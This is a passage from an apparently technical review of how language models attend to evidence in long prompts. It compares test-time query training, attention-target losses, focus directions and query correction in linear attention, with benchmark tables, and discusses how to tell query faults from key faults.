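| Code, 7,450 | 17.2% | 0.26 | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| Code, 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.12 | 20.2% | 0.35 |
| Bank log, 512 | 36.0% | 0.46 | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| Bank log, 2,536 | 6.0% | 0.22 | 14.4% | 0.41 |
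| Bank log, 5,120 | 2.5% | 0.11 | 10.0% | 0.36 |
| Bank log, 9,560 | 1.0% | 0.04 | 8.4% | 0.25 |

Reasoning did better at 512 tokens, but query training did better at every greater length. Query training also kept much more attention on the evidence, though it still missed more than 90% of the errors in the longest logs.

On two sets of long-document tasks, query training raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 12.6 and 14.1 points over a plain answer. Its advantage over other uses of the same compute was smaller.

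| Average score, Qwen3-4B | Plain answer | Reasoning | Vote among eight shorter attempts | Query training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 36.6 | 39.6 |
| ZeroScrolls | 18.4 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 32.5 |

The lead was 6.1 and 8.6 points over reasoning and about 3 and 4 over the vote. Some of this lead may come from tuning, since the researchers chose the best of six learning rates for each dataset but ran reasoning with the model's recommended settings. But their timings suggest that reasoning had the larger budget. With a 32,000-token prompt, the 32 training steps took as long as generating 341 tokens, far fewer than the 8,192 allowed for reasoning.

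The averages also include some losses. On summaries of meetings, query training lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 10.9 to 8.6.

### Training towards selected evidence

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EASE-TTT*, replaced the text-prediction loss with one that depends on the question. They split the prompt into chunks, score each by how much it helps the model predict the question's words, and keep the best four. They then define a target distribution $\pi$ that spreads 60% of the attention over the tokens in those chunks and 40% over the rest. Over 15 steps, small adapters in the query matrices learn to bring one layer's attention closer to $\pi$. For a single head, the gradient is

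$$\nabla_q L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \Big(\sum_i a_i k_i - \sum_i \pi_i k_i\Big)$$

This has the same form as the gradient of $-\log a_t$, with a weighted average of keys in place of the single target key. The pull towards the selected chunks no longer shrinks when they receive little attention.

| Average over six question-answering tasks | Plain answer | Query-only training | EASE-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
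| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.5 | 22.4 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.7 | 25.3 | 25.8 |

The gains over query-only training are small and uneven. In Llama, the new method did worse on three of the six tasks.

A further comparison, using Qwen3-1.7B, separates the effect of the training text from the effect of the loss. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages, the model scored 30.4 without training and 33.4 after training on random stretches of text. Training on the selected chunks gave 30.5 with the text-prediction loss and 36.6 with the attention loss. On this task, the selected chunks therefore helped only with the attention loss. On the two other tasks in this comparison, the attention loss was ahead by 2.2 and 0.9 points.

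Query-side training may also change keys and values. Yuan and colleagues describe a fresh pass over the prompt at each step. If the adapters are active during that pass, they alter the residual stream at the document's tokens, and therefore the keys and values in later layers.

### Focus directions

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* trains pairs of vectors called focus directions, one for a head's queries and one for its keys. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B received a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. Adding both vectors at moderate strength in 20 selected heads raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%, but at about three times that strength, accuracy fell to 45.8%.

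The researchers report no run with only one of the two vectors, so the experiment doesn't show which one did the work.

Much of the extra attention came from the attention sink, the first few tokens of a prompt, which often absorb a head's surplus attention. In the head that attended most to the right document, a mild version of the vectors raised that document's share from 0.21 to 0.31. The sink's share fell from 0.11 to 0.03, while the other 19 documents together stayed at 0.51. The vectors thus increased the head's total attention to the documents but did little to reduce its attention to the wrong ones. When the researchers instead used the known label to increase attention to the right document in 20 heads, accuracy reached 91.6%.

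Results on a broader set of long-prompt tasks were mixed. Positive or negative focus directions reportedly improved 34 of 48 task categories, but the researchers tried four settings per category. If each setting had an independent 50% chance of a small improvement, at least one would show an improvement about 94% of the time.

### Correcting the query in linear attention

Linear attention has no softmax, so strong matches can't suppress weak ones. In its simplest form, its fixed-size memory and its output for a query are

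$$S = \sum_j k_j^\top v_j, \qquad o = qS = \sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

With many stored entries, small contributions from irrelevant ones can drown out the target. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Read Everything*, correct the query just before it reads the memory:

$$q' = q\,(I - \lambda \Sigma)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the keys so far, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the query. The correction shrinks the query most in the directions where the stored keys vary most.

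Suppose the keys vary only along the first of two coordinates, with variance 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.75. The query (1, 1) then becomes (0.4, 1). A target key at (0, 1) keeps its score of 1, while a rival key at (0.8, 0.6) drops from 1.4 to 0.92, so the target now ranks first. If the target lay along the first coordinate, the same correction would lower its score.

Le and colleagues trained models of two linear-attention designs with and without the correction. At 1.3 billion parameters, the correction raised accuracy at finding a random identifier in a 4,000-token prompt from 29.2% to 64.8% in one design and from 6.0% to 46.6% in the other. But in a smaller model of the first design, the correction lowered accuracy on the same task with a 1,000-token prompt from 39.8% to 11.0%. It also slows text generation by about 35%.

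The improvement doesn't show that the original queries were poor. The researchers trained each model from scratch, so the models with the correction may also have learned different keys. The algebra gives a stronger reason. Because $\Sigma$ is symmetric,

$$q(I - \lambda\Sigma) \cdot k_j = q \cdot k_j(I - \lambda\Sigma)$$

Shrinking every stored key in the same way would give exactly the same scores and output. This repair can be described equally well as correcting the query or the keys, so its success doesn't show which was at fault.

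### When reasoning helps in a long prompt

Bansal and colleagues attribute the decline of reasoning in long prompts to dilution. If a head at a reasoning token gives the target an attention share of $a_t$, then for any direction $u$ its output satisfies

$$o \cdot u \leq a_t\,(v_t \cdot u) + (1 - a_t)\max_{j \neq t}\,(v_j \cdot u)$$

If an entry gets 1% of the attention weight, the remaining 99% is on other entries. Later tokens can attend to the reasoning token, but that doesn't help if the reasoning token never retrieved the evidence.

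But the bound applies to each query separately, and reasoning produces new queries. If the first reasoning steps establish what to look for, a later token may give the target most of its attention. Bansal and colleagues allow for this exception, and *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* shows that it can be important.

In one experiment, models had to count up to 20 similar records hidden in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Across 12 comparisons, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, certain heads spread their attention over all the records. When the models reasoned, they listed the records, and other heads attended to each one just before the model wrote it. Disabling the heads selected for this behavior in Qwen3-8B raised the failure rate for the next record by 60 points, compared with 10 for random heads.

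The reasoning text also helped form the next query. In lists without numbers, the researchers copied the internal state at the end of one listed record to the end of the record before it. In 24 of 30 trials, Qwen then skipped a record and continued from the later point. By the time Qwen gave the total, it no longer needed the passage. Erasing the vectors for the original records left accuracy at 97%, while erasing the vectors for the list Qwen had written reduced it to 1%.

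Reasoning still became less reliable as passages grew. The table shows accuracy on passages with five records.

| Model | 1,000 tokens, no reasoning | 1,000 tokens, reasoning | 20,000 tokens, no reasoning | 20,000 tokens, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37% | 100% | 33% | 43% |
| Nemotron v2 9B | 40% | 100% | 3% | 33% |
| Nemotron 3 4B | 47% | 97% | 13% | 73% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 97% | 17% | 70% |

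The researchers suggest that errors accumulate across lookups. If each of $N$ lookups fails independently with probability $\gamma$, all of them succeed with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$. With a 2% error rate, the chance that every lookup succeeds is 90% for five records and 67% for 20. With a 10% error rate, it is 59% for five and 12% for 20.

The two studies are consistent. Reasoning helps when each step can identify the next entry and that entry receives enough attention. The records have a distinctive form, so a head can find the next one. A faulty transaction looks much like the correct ones around it, and the question doesn't indicate where it is, so the model has to check them all. Copying out the longest log would take about 9,560 tokens, more than the 8,192 allowed for reasoning. The limit can't fully explain the failure, because accuracy had already fallen to 6% at 2,536 tokens.

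Reasoning can still help with long prompts. On LongBench-v2, it raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 6.5 points and Qwen3-8B's by 10.

### Why a successful repair does not reveal the cause

In the locker example, weakening the key of "42" instead of the query also lowers the token's share of attention to 58%. Training the query with the $-\log a_t$ loss then raises the share to 78% after one step and 91% after four. The query didn't cause the problem, but changing it compensates for the weak key. Some change to the query would raise attention to nearly any target.

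A successful key repair also doesn't show whether the query or the key was at fault, and neither does a successful attention bias like the one that corrected outdated answers. Even when the query is the weak part, raising the number for Ben in the key of "42" from 4 to 16 brings the share back to 96%.

The code and bank-log tasks probably involve this kind of compensation, since the growing number of rivals may have been the main cause of failure there.

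### Comparing query and key repairs fairly

A fairer test compares a query repair with a key repair of equal size. A good measure of size is how much the repair would change the target's lead in a healthy lookup. Vector length is the wrong measure because it depends on the head's coordinates. All four repairs in the next table bring Ben's code back to 96%.

| Fault | Repair to the number for Ben | Size in a healthy lookup |
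|---|---|---|
| Weak query | Query, from 0.5 to 2 | 3 |
| Weak query | Key, from 4 to 16 | 12 |
| Weak key | Key, from 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Weak key | Query, from 2 to 8 | 12 |

The repair on the wrong side has to be four times as large. If both repairs are limited to a size of 3, the one on the faulty side restores the share to 96% and the other reaches only 74%. The difference is less clear in real heads, so the researcher should first try the test on faults with a known cause, damaging only the queries in some prompts and only the keys in others. If the query repair fixes both groups equally well, its success on natural failures doesn't show which side is at fault.

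The repairs also have to work on new documents. Using one set of matched pairs, the researcher can average the difference between the queries in successful and failed runs, and do the same for the target's keys. The researcher then tests each average as a fixed repair on other documents where the target is known. Both repairs need the same amount of tuning, and random vectors of the same size serve as controls. Multiplying all queries by a matrix would not distinguish a query problem from a key problem because, ignoring position encoding, multiplying all keys by the matrix's transpose gives the same scores.

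Judging a repair also means counting the correct answers it breaks. The four training steps that compensated for the weak key changed the query by about (−0.90, 0.45, −0.90, 0). If the same change carried over to a question about Ana's code in an intact document, her code's share would fall from 96% to 77%. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 prompts correctly, a repair that corrects 40% of the errors but breaks 10% of the right answers fixes 120 answers and breaks 70, for a net gain of only 50.

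It is hard to design a query change that helps without affecting other lookups. *Don't Lose Focus* tried to prevent steering from moving any attention by removing the directions in which keys vary most. Removing directions that covered 20% of the variation preserved ordinary ability but eliminated most of the steering effect. A test of a query repair therefore has to report both the answers the repair corrects and the answers it breaks at the same strength.
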